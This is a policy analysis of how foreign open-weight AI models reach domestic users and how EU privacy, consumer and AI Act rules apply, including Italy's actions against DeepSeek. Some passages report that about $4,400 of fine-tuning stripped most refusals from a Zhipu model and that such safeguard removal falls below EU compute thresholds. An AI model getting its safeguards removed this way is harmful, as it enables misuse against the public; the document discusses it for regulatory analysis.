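# Foreign open-weight AI models and the limits of domestic safety rules

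## How a model released abroad comes into use at home

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights the developer has put online for anyone to download. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it answers a question. Anyone with the file and a strong enough computer can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Chinese companies now lead the field: DeepSeek, Alibaba with its Qwen models, Moonshot AI with Kimi, and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) with GLM. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that they overtook American developers in total downloads in the summer of 2025. Laws on AI safety are mostly national, and many place their main duties on the developer. When the developer is abroad, a government that wants those duties to protect its own citizens therefore has to ask who else, between the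 developer and the user, it can hold to account.

### Weights, fine-tuning and derivatives

In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from closed and fully open-source ones. Customers can use closed models only through an interface that the developer controls or approves, while developers of fully open-source models release the code and training data along with the weights. Hardly any prominent model is fully open source. Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. An outsider who downloads Qwen gets a working model but very little information about how it was made.

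Training a leading model from scratch costs millions of dollars, but altering one costs far less. Some people fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of their own examples, such as past support conversations. This adjusts the weights so that the model does that job better. Others compress the weights so that the model fits on a modest machine (quantisation), merge two models into one, or convert the file to suit a particular chip. Each result is a derivative, which its maker can upload under a new name.

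Licences seldom prevent domestic use. Of 178 Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters (weights) that Hugging Face, the largest model hub, tracked in 2026, 59 percent carried the Apache 2.0 licence and 22 percent the MIT, according to eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*. Both licences allow commercial use and modification, and Apache's copyright permission is irrevocable. Terms may be tightening, however. *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint report of November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, notes that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

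### Five routes to the user

The same foreign model can reach domestic users by quite different routes, and how the law applies depends far more on the route than on the model.

| Route | Who holds the user's data | Who can change or withdraw the model | Who is within a domestic regulator's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's app or website | The developer, abroad | The developer, at any time | App stores and network operators; the developer itself only if it has staff or assets in the country, or chooses to comply |
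| The developer's API | The developer, and the domestic company whose software sends the requests | The developer, at any time | The domestic company |
| A domestic host | The host, and any business that buys access from it | The host | The host and its business customers |
| A private copy | Whoever runs the copy, and any cloud company they rent from | Whoever runs the copy | The same people, provided the regulator knows of them |
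| A derivative inside another product | The product's seller and its suppliers | The product's seller | The seller, if it does business in the country |

The developer's app is an ordinary foreign web service that sends every prompt to the developer's servers. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 the House Select Committee called DeepSeek's app and website "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". That complaint would apply even if DeepSeek had never released open weights.

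An API lets one company's software send requests to a model on another company's servers. The same data crosses the same border, but it first passes through a domestic business. Although the business's customers may not know where their words go, a regulator can ask the business why it chose that supplier.

A domestic host downloads the weights, runs them on its own machines and sells access. The foreign developer doesn't see the prompts and can't shut the service off. But a model's name doesn't reliably indicate who is running it. A customer who picks a DeepSeek model on a brokerage service such as OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many suppliers, may be sent to an American host or to DeepSeek itself, depending on the settings.

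An organisation or a hobbyist can also run a private copy of the weights for its own purposes without telling anyone. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that such a copy can stay in use even if the developer later changes the terms for newer versions. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction could close the apps and APIs and hold back future releases, but every existing copy would keep running. This independence also makes dangerous flaws harder to fix, because a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

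Derivatives inside other products are the hardest to see. The committees describe a model that someone has "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". One of their examples is the coding tool Cursor, whose maker built its flagship model on one of Moonshot's. This became public only after an outside developer recognised the original. Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters that appeared between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to a Hugging Face report that 腾讯科技 (Tencent's technology desk) summarised in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国"抄作业"*. The finding is less dramatic than it sounds, because "adaptation" includes compressed versions and conversions for particular chips, of which the chipmaker AMD alone uploaded a great many. Still, a buyer who sees an American company's name on a large open model cannot infer that the model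 began in America.

### Affirmative safety and published weights

An affirmative safety requirement requires a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing or selling it, and missing evidence counts against the developer. Governments regulate medicines this way. A company must submit trial results before selling a drug, and the regulator can refuse approval without proving that the drug is harmful. Most consumer products face looser rules, under which companies can sell a product without first proving it safe and the state intervenes once someone identifies a defect.

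Such a rule is at least workable for a closed model from a domestic company. The developer has the training records and its own test results, knows which safeguards it added and how well they worked, and can keep the model off the market until the regulator is satisfied. If problems appear after release, the developer can switch the model off.

Published foreign weights strain this arrangement first of all because the party able to produce the evidence is abroad. A developer with no office or sales in the country has little reason to compile a safety file for its regulator. The regulator can turn to the domestic host or the company using the model. Because these companies have the weights, they can test how the model behaves, and they can examine its internals in ways that no customer of a closed model can. But they do not know what data the developer used, what behaviour it rewarded, or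 what its testers found before release, and Mozilla's finding on the sixteen releases suggests that they will not learn this from the download page. A domestic host could therefore meet a rule that requires test results on a particular use, but not one that requires the developer's file.

The other difficulty is that nobody can undo a release. Prior-approval regimes rely on recall when the evidence for an approval turns out to be wrong. A hub can stop new downloads from a model's page by deleting it, but copies already on other machines remain, and their owners can upload them elsewhere.

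Derivatives make the problem worse because evidence about a model covers only the version tested. Suppose a developer did submit a file that relied on the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The House committees reported that about $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent, according to the blog Bot Mutiny in *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). After such a change, the file would still describe the original accurately but would be nearly worthless as a guide to the altered copy. The same problem applies to any open-weight model from any country, including a domestic one that passed every test before its release.

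### How much use there is

Price explains much of the demand. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 lists at $4.40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), against $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). American companies may also want easier customisation and an alternative to a handful of proprietary suppliers, as the chairmen of the two House committees investigating the models' security risks acknowledged in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

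The most commonly quoted figure is the number of Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face. The hub's report of 30 November 2026, as relayed by 凤凰网科技, put it at more than 170,000. In March, Hugging Face (2026) had counted 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. A summer count quoted by Constellation Research was 151,448, with 180 to 210 added each day. Four months at that rate would bring the total to roughly 175,000, which is consistent with the hub's November figure. Open Source For You gave 300,000 in August, which shows how much the count depends on how a derivative is defined.

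Each of these derivatives is a page on one hub that its uploader, or the hub, has linked to a Qwen model. Some are little more than compressed copies, and most get hardly any use. 腾讯科技 reported that 85.6 percent of all models on the hub have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. The count also omits companies that fine-tune Qwen for their own purposes and upload nothing. It is good evidence of which open models people prefer to build on, but close to useless for estimating how many people at home are talking to a Chinese model.

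Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use, though they look more solid. According to Hugging Face's own analysis, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the site in the year to March 2026. Lambert and Brand, who track about 1,500 language models, put total downloads of Chinese models at 1.15 billion by the same month, about 56 percent of all downloads in their regional comparison, against 723 million for American models. The shares differ because Hugging Face counts every kind of model on the site, including the many from individuals and groups with no clear home country. Both sources count any request for a model's file as a download. An automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds one each time, while a company that fetches a model once and serves it to millions of customers from its own servers may add only one.

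Among models whose size is known, those under 1 billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads in the hub's history, and those above 100 billion account for 1 percent, according to 腾讯科技. Rules about catastrophic misuse target the most capable models, which mostly fall in that 1 percent, so a headline share of downloads is very weak evidence about them.

Traffic on OpenRouter is the closest available measure of use. Open Source For You reported that Chinese models handled 34.25 trillion of the 69 trillion tokens that passed through it in the week of 3 to 9 August 2026, just under half. Lambert and Brand found that the Chinese share among open models alone rose from 2.8 percent to over 70 percent in the fourteen months to January 2026, though their OpenRouter data covered only the ten busiest open models each month. These shares probably overstate the Chinese position in the wider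 market, because OpenRouter's customers can easily compare prices and switch models, and because the count leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The count also leaves out every private copy, which has the opposite effect. None of these figures separates users by country, which a national regulator would want to know first.

The House report covers adoption inside particular companies. The committees opened their inquiry in April 2026 and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. They called the three "illustrative, not exhaustive", so the cases show how adoption happens but not how common it is. The chairmen also want Chinese models out of federal contract work and chose their examples to support an argument, but the usage figures come from the companies.

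Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, IANS reported. Airbnb is using these private copies on a large scale while American customers' data stays on American servers. The committees accept that this arrangement substantially reduces the risk of sending the data directly to China. The figures count messages and documents, and do not measure how many people were involved, how much of Airbnb's support work still goes to humans or other models, or how much harm a bad answer could do. Airbnb and DoorDash both said that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, so spending data would capture almost none of this kind of use.

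DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in what it called a "non-trivial" way, meaning at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs. A modest experiment at a large company could pass that threshold. The committees' finding that replacing a model could take up to six months concerns one model embedded in a larger system. DoorDash said that it could move most of its other uses elsewhere almost immediately.

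## Data-protection orders: Italy's block of DeepSeek and its limits

Regulators first moved against the developer's own app and website, using privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, governs how organisations may use information about identifiable people. It covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, so a European authority could open a case against a Chinese chatbot company without waiting for rules on AI models. Italy's authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante privacy), opened one less than two weeks after DeepSeek released its app worldwide.

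### Three days in January 2025

Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, a law firm's note on the case, begins with a complaint from Altroconsumo, one of Italy's leading consumer organisations. On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, wrote to Hangzhou DeepSeek and its subsidiary Beijing DeepSeek, the companies behind the DeepSeek service. It asked what personal data they collected, from where, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. It also asked what data they had used to train the system and, if they had scraped personal data from the web, how they had informed the people concerned. They had 20 days to answer, according to Garante privacy's *IA* (2025), the press release of that day.

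DeepSeek answered the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to its handling of personal data. The authority called this reply "entirely unsatisfactory" (Garante privacy, *Intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). On 30 January, with more than two weeks of the deadline left, it imposed a "definitive limitation" on both companies' processing of the personal data of people in Italy. This was in effect an order to stop, and it applied as soon as DeepSeek received it, while the investigation continued.

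Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order itself, is short and rests on these grounds:

| GDPR provision | What it requires | What the Garante found |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(2)(a) | Foreign companies must follow the GDPR when they offer services to people in the EU | DeepSeek "unquestionably" offered its service in Italy |
| Article 31 | Companies must cooperate with the authority | The reply left the main questions unanswered |
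| Articles 12 to 14 | Companies must tell people clearly how they use their data | The privacy policy was incomplete and in English only |
| Article 6 | Each use of data needs a legal basis | The policy did not give one for each use |
| Chapter III | People can see, correct and erase their data, among other rights | The missing information undermined those rights |
| Article 32 | Companies must keep data secure | DeepSeek stored the data in China, without the required safeguards |
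| Article 27 | A foreign company must appoint a representative in the EU | DeepSeek had appointed nobody |

Most of these are paperwork faults that a willing company could fix in weeks. Data storage in China would be harder to fix, and the order covers it in one sentence. None of the findings concerns what the model can do or how DeepSeek trained it. The authority had asked about training two days earlier, but it treated the lack of an answer only as a failure to cooperate.

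DeepSeek's claim that the GDPR did not apply was weak but had some basis. Under the regulation's recitals, a company does not offer a service to people in the EU merely because they can reach its website. Authorities look for signs of intent, such as a local language or currency, and DeepSeek had neither an Italian privacy policy nor Italian advertising. But its app had been in the Italian app stores until that week. The Garante did not set out its evidence that DeepSeek was offering a service to people in the EU.

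### What changed for Italian users

When the Garante checked on 30 January, the DeepSeek app was no longer available in Apple's or Google's store, but the website still worked. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, which it blamed on large-scale attacks on its service, but existing users could log in as before.

The authority sent the order through the Italian embassy in Beijing, which passed it to the Chinese foreign ministry and warned that it could not guarantee any cooperation from the Chinese side, according to Garante privacy's *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026). DeepSeek's reply showed that it had received the order. The company told the authority that it had no technical means of blocking access from Italy. The annual report credits DeepSeek with partial compliance for removing the app, but the company had announced the removal the day before the order.

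A company that ignores such an order can be fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and Italian law adds a criminal penalty. The fine would be hard to collect from DeepSeek, which offers the chatbot for free and has no premises outside China, so Italy has very little to seize.

As far as the public record shows, the order remains in force in late 2026. The press summary of Garante privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), dated 2 July 2026, lists the order first among the authority's main actions of the year. Neither the summary nor the report's account of the case mentions a withdrawal, a final decision or a fine.

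The Greek, Austrian and French authorities have also opened inquiries. When a company has an establishment in the EU, one national authority usually leads on its cross-border cases. DeepSeek has no EU establishment, so each authority can act against it, but only for its own territory. The authorities exchange information in a task force on generative AI under the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together.

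### The consumer case

A separate Italian body, the competition and consumer authority AGCM, got much more out of DeepSeek by making narrower demands. It opened a case on 2 April 2025 over hallucinations, the false or invented statements that chatbots produce. DeepSeek's only general warning, "Generated by AI, for reference only", appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian. According to the company's own filing, *Formulario impegni* (2025), the AGCM's first letter went unanswered, and the authority had to publish the notice in its bulletin on 16 June. By September DeepSeek had hired lawyers in Milan, attended a hearing and offered a list of commitments.

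Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2025), accepted DeepSeek's commitments on 16 December, made them binding and closed the case without finding an infringement. The decision became public on 5 January 2026, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026). DeepSeek agreed to put a permanent warning about hallucinations, in Italian, on its sign-up page and below the chat box, add another to answers on medical, legal and financial questions, and translate its terms of use. It had 90 days to do so, and a breach can bring a fine of between €10,000 and €10 million. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) reports that the permanent warnings were in place by 30 April and that the authority reached similar settlements with the French developer Mistral and a chatbot service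 called Nova AI.

DeepSeek also promised to reduce the hallucinations themselves by filtering its training data more carefully, training the model further on specially written questions and answers, and drawing on reliable sources through live search. The first two measures could in principle improve the weights it publishes in future. But the commitment includes no target rate or test, so the AGCM would struggle to prove a breach. The warnings appear on DeepSeek's website and app, so people who download a model don't get them.

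The settlement is hard to reconcile with the privacy order, and it makes the claim that DeepSeek has no technical means of blocking Italy hard to believe. DeepSeek agreed to show its terms in Italian to anyone with an Italian IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and roughly locates it. If the company can recognise Italian connections to switch languages, it can also refuse them, although some users would get round a refusal with a VPN, which disguises their location. When AGCM officials tried the chatbot on 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the Garante's order, it replied to them in Italian.

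The AGCM has thus improved DeepSeek's service for Italian users, while the Garante has forbidden the company to handle their data. DeepSeek was probably more cooperative with the AGCM because it could add a banner and keep operating, whereas a chatbot that may not process its users' data has to leave the country. The settlement with the AGCM may still help the Garante. The AGCM noted that the Italian terms would be the first national version of the site anywhere, and a company that writes terms for Italians can hardly claim that it does not offer them a service.

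A third Italian regulator, the communications authority AGCom, also wanted the case. It declined to give the AGCM an opinion because it regarded DeepSeek as a kind of search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, which AGCom enforces in Italy. The AGCM disagreed, partly because search is an optional button in the chatbot (Cordone, 2026, *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence*). But nobody disputes that the DSA covers app stores, and the data-protection commissioner in Berlin had already tried to use it against DeepSeek through them.

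### Berlin and Seoul

In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Unlike DeepSeek, both companies have offices and a great deal of revenue at stake in Europe.

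An app store that receives an Article 16 notice must examine it promptly but decides for itself whether to remove the app. A platform that knowingly leaves illegal content up can lose its protection from liability. But a notice establishes that knowledge only if a careful platform could see the illegality without a detailed legal analysis, which was difficult in this case. Kamp relied on the GDPR's rules on transferring data abroad, arguing that DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data was protected in China to a standard equivalent to the EU's. Under the EDPB's guidelines, data that a user sends directly to a foreign company does not count as a transfer, because no exporter in the EU is involved. The Italian order does not cite the transfer rules. A store that wanted to keep the app would therefore have had a reasonable argument. Removing the app would also have left the website available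 and the app on phones where it was already installed.

South Korea dealt with DeepSeek directly and let it resume app downloads after it changed its data practices. After the Personal Information Protection Commission began asking questions, DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, and suspended new downloads on 15 February 2025. Existing users kept the app, and the website stayed up. Several Korean ministries had separately blocked DeepSeek on official computers. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. The data included the text of prompts, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending prompts there, revised its privacy policy for Korean users and let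 them opt out of having their prompts used for training. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

On this evidence, the Korean approach did more for users' privacy. The commission found out where the data was going and stopped the worst of the transfers in about ten weeks, while the Garante's published account records no change in how DeepSeek handles Italians' data. But Korea's success depended on DeepSeek wanting to return to the market. A company indifferent to that market could have ignored the commission as easily as DeepSeek ignored Berlin.

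### A copy on an Italian company's server

The Garante's order names two companies and limits the processing they carry out "in the context of the DeepSeek service", meaning the app, the website, software and related services. DeepSeek's API is plausibly a related service. However strictly the Garante enforced it, the order would not cover an Italian insurer that downloaded DeepSeek's weights and used them to summarise claims on its own machines. The order does not name the insurer, and neither DeepSeek company would receive the claimants' data. The Berlin notice and the Korean suspension would not have applied to the insurer either, since both concerned the app.

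The insurer still has to obey the GDPR. Because it decides why and how to use the claimants' data, it is the "controller" under the regulation and must itself meet the duties that DeepSeek neglected. It needs a legal basis for putting claims through the model, and it must tell claimants about it. Health records need a further justification under stricter rules. If the use is likely to put people at high risk, the insurer must assess that risk in writing before it starts. It has to secure the prompts, outputs and any logs, and respond to claimants who ask to see or correct their data. If it rents servers, it needs a contract that binds the cloud company to its instructions. If the model's output effectively decides a claim without human involvement, the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions also apply.

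Running a private copy of the model on European servers means the insurer doesn't have to export claimants' data to China. If it used the API, it would have to show that the data stayed protected there, which Kamp said DeepSeek had failed to do. Fine-tuning the model on old claims, however, is a new use of the data and needs its own legal basis. The fine-tuned weights may also reproduce details from the claims, so publishing them as a derivative could disclose customers' records.

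Consumer law also applies to whoever sells the service, whichever company trained the model. On 16 November 2026 the AGCM opened a case against Use AI, a subscription that bundles DeepSeek with GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust* reports that the alleged faults include inadequate warnings about hallucinations.

### Personal data inside the weights

Language models can sometimes repeat names, contact details or whole passages from their training data. If the weights contain personal data in this sense, the insurer may be processing information about people who have never dealt with it, and the developer may have collected that information unlawfully. The EDPB addressed this problem in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request.

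The first question in the opinion is whether the model is anonymous. A model qualifies only if the chance of extracting training subjects' personal data from it, or of obtaining the data through ordinary queries, is insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Authorities must assess each model individually. Publishing the weights makes the test harder to pass, because an attacker can examine the file directly for as long as they like, with no operator to limit queries or notice a suspicious pattern.

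If the model is anonymous, unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful, and the insurer has to account only for the data it feeds in. If the model is not anonymous and a different organisation deploys it, authorities should ask whether that organisation appropriately assessed how the developer obtained the data. They should consider where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found an infringement. The assessment should be more thorough for riskier uses.

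An Italian company would find this assessment difficult for almost any open-weight model, because prominent releases lack a proper description of their training data, as Mozilla found. The company could test whether the model repeats personal details, read what the developer has published, and look for rulings. The Garante's order would not settle whether the training was lawful, because it declares the operation of the chatbot unlawful and makes no finding about how the model was trained. If an authority did rule that DeepSeek had trained a model unlawfully, companies using the weights could no longer claim not to know. The EDPB lists erasing the model among the possible remedies, but an authority would have to find each copy and act against its holder.

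Regulators disagree about whether language models contain personal data. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that they do not, because training breaks text into fragments and keeps only statistical relations between them. On that view, storing the weights involves no personal data, and a developer's unlawful training does not make a deployer's use unlawful. The EDPB's case-by-case test fits better with experiments in which researchers have extracted real people's details from models, but it leaves a small company with a technical question it may not be equipped to answer.

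The EDPB's test concerns only personal data. A model could pass it and still give a user competent help with a cyberattack, so any duty to check for that has to come from elsewhere, such as the EU's AI Act. The GDPR also exempts household activity, so it does not apply to a hobbyist who runs the weights at home for purely personal purposes.

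## EU duties on those who integrate, fine-tune or deploy a foreign model

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI models separately from the products that companies build with them. A model that can do many kinds of task is a "general-purpose AI model". Whoever develops one and puts it on the EU market under their own name is its "provider", and has duties under the Act wherever they are based. A product built on the model, such as a customer-service chatbot, is an "AI system". The system has its own provider, usually the company that built it. An organisation that uses it in its work is a "deployer". If an Italian insurer builds a claims tool for its own staff on Alibaba's Qwen model, the insurer is both provider and deployer of the tool, and Alibaba remains the provider of the model.

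The Act does not spell out how these roles apply when a file passes freely from one company to the next. The European Commission (2025) explained its interpretation in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

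### When a free download counts as entering the market

A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The Commission's examples include uploading a model to a public hub for direct download. The developer who uploads the model is the provider, even if another company runs the hub. Moonshot can therefore become a provider in the EU by posting Kimi on Hugging Face, even if it has no European customers or employees. DeepSeek told the Italian privacy authority that it had not entered the Italian market, but that reply would be much harder to defend under the Commission's example.

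"Commercial activity" plainly covers a company that gives away weights to win customers for its paid API, but probably not a student who posts a fine-tuned model for fun. EU product law also traditionally applies to online sellers who target buyers in the EU, and a developer whose download page is open to the whole world could argue that it targets nobody in particular.

Very small models may be exempt for a different reason. The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 operations, roughly what a model with a billion parameters needs on a large dataset. Some of the tiny models that dominate downloads fall below that threshold, so their developers have no model-level duties.

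Under Article 54 of the Act, a provider outside the EU must normally appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing its model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and responds to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models. But the Act's fines for breaking those rules fall on the provider. If the provider has no assets in Europe, the AI Office has very little to collect a fine from, even when there is a representative.

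### The open-source exemption

Most Chinese open-weight developers do not have to appoint a representative, because the Act relieves providers of open-source models of several duties.

| Duty of the model's provider | Closed model | Open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
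| Appoint an EU representative, if based abroad | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | No | No | Yes |

According to the Act's recitals, the exemption exists because open models help research and publishing the weights already provides a good deal of transparency. But published weights reveal little about the training data, so the copyright policy and the public summary are still required.

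A European business that builds on a closed model is entitled to documentation of its capabilities and limits, while one that builds on an open model may have to work them out for itself (second row of the table). The exemption does require the developer to publish basic usage information, including the model's capabilities and limitations and how to integrate it, but this is closer to an instruction manual than to a record of how the developer tested the model.

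To qualify, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. Apache 2.0 and MIT, the usual licences for large Chinese releases, should easily meet these conditions. The guidelines also allow a licence to require attribution, to make people share their own versions on the same terms, or to restrict dangerous uses in a proportionate way.

A model whose licence sets commercial conditions generally doesn't qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include limiting use to research, requiring an additional licence above a certain number of users, and requiring separate commercial licences for particular uses. Moonshot's terms for large commercial users of Kimi K3 would probably disqualify that model. A developer can still sell a hosted version or technical support, as long as people can use the free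 version without buying anything.

Stricter terms therefore bring more duties. If two companies release similar models below the systemic-risk threshold and only one charges its largest users, only that company must provide the documentation and appoint a representative.

### Systemic-risk models

A general-purpose model does not qualify for the exemption under any licence if it poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Commission's examples include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will.

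The exemption's rationale does not extend to these risks, because publishing a model's weights lets anyone inspect them but does not show that the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities. The Act's recitals also stress early notification for models planned for open release, because the necessary measures may be harder to apply after release.

DeepSeek exposed a weakness in the threshold. Training its V3 model, the basis of the chatbot that alarmed European regulators in early 2025, took only about a third of 10^25 operations by the usual estimation method. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported that EU policymakers were considering changing the threshold in response. The July guidelines still used 10^25, but the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

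A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The comparison is with the most advanced models at the time, so a Chinese company whose model trails the best closed ones by some months could reasonably argue this. But it would have to notify the Commission first, it would bear the burden of proof, and the full duties would apply until the Commission agreed. The Commission would not accept the model's safeguards as grounds for leaving the category, since it regards them as a way of managing systemic risk.

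### When the integrator becomes the provider

A company that builds a foreign model into a product normally becomes the provider of the product but not of the model. The developer is the model's provider if it has already made the model available in the EU, or if the company obtained the model outside the EU and brought it in as part of a product. In the second case, the model enters the EU market with the product, and the developer is responsible for the model even if it had no part in the sale.

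The exception applies when the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", and the exclusion must cover use of the model in products intended for the EU. Tencent, for example, stated in its 2024 licence for Hunyuan-Large that the licence did not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. When the exception applies, the company that builds the model into a product and brings it to the EU market also becomes the model's provider.

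This rule is fair to the developer, who should not answer for a market it has declined to enter, but it puts the integrator in a nearly impossible position. The integrator would have to summarise training content it never saw and provide technical documentation for a training process it did not run. The open-source exemption would not help, because a licence that forbids use in the EU is not free and open-source. Under such a licence, the integrator might not even have the right to use the model. A sensible company would choose a different one, so the rule deters use of the model more than it gets the duties done.

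It is uncertain how clear the exclusion has to be. A developer's licence can forbid use in the EU while the weights remain on a hub where Europeans can download them. The guidelines describe the exception for models first supplied outside the EU, and a model on a hub that serves the whole world doesn't clearly belong to that category. The Commission leaves such cases to individual assessment.

### The one-third test for fine-tuners

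The Act does not specify when someone who fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of the modified version. The Commission considers them its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than one third of the computing used to train the original.

Researchers commonly estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights.

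Alibaba's Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, according to published figures. Its original training therefore took about 6.9 × 10^24 operations (6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion), which puts the one-third threshold at about 2.3 × 10^24. A company that fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens, equivalent to a large archive of support conversations, uses about 1.9 × 10^20 operations (6 × 32 billion × 1 billion), roughly 12,000 times less than the threshold.

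| Training run on the 32-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| One third of the original | 12 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Fallback threshold, if the original compute is unknown | about 174 billion | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| A company's fine-tuning | 1 billion | 1.9 × 10^20 |

The number of parameters is the same in both runs, so it cancels out, and the company would have to train on a third as much text as Alibaba did. Almost nobody outside a major AI developer could afford to do that or would want to. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning data takes more computing on a larger model, so a fixed limit would have penalised people simply for working with large models.

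The fallback threshold applies to fine-tuners who cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. It is one third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and one third of 10^25 for a systemic-risk model. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the fallback would lower the threshold by a factor of about 70. A developer that does not disclose its training compute can thus make its customers more likely to become providers, although fine-tuning on a billion tokens would still fall well short of the threshold.

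A fine-tuner whose modification meets the threshold must provide documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary, but only for the modification. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified model is presumed to be one too, and the fine-tuner must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

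Compute is a poor guide to the change that matters most for safety, which is the removal of a model's safeguards. Removing most of the refusals from Zhipu's newest model cost $4,400. If all of that went on renting advanced chips at $2 an hour, and each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it would buy about 3 × 10^21 operations, a tenth of even the lowest fallback threshold. Someone can therefore strip out a model's safeguards, publish the result under a new name and remain far below the level at which the Commission expects provider duties to begin.

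In its FAQ, the European Commission tells fine-tuners that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one third. A company that relied on this would have a good defence, even though the Commission could reply that one third is only an indicator and that removing the safeguards from a systemic-risk model significantly changes its systemic risk.

There is still a case for a high threshold. Hugging Face hosts so many Qwen derivatives that a low threshold could turn thousands of people who had changed very little into providers. The guidelines also imply that the original developer should anticipate modifications that take little compute. They move the safety duties to the fine-tuner only after a very large modification, because the developer could not reasonably foresee its effect on risk. The removal of refusals is foreseeable, so the developer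 of a systemic-risk model ought to cover it in its risk assessment before publishing the weights. This division of labour is sensible when the developer is willing to do the assessment.

### Duties that remain on the company using the model

The insurer that runs Qwen below the one-third threshold has no duties for the model, but it still has duties for its claims tool, and these depend mostly on what the tool does. The AI Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, postponed the most demanding of them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

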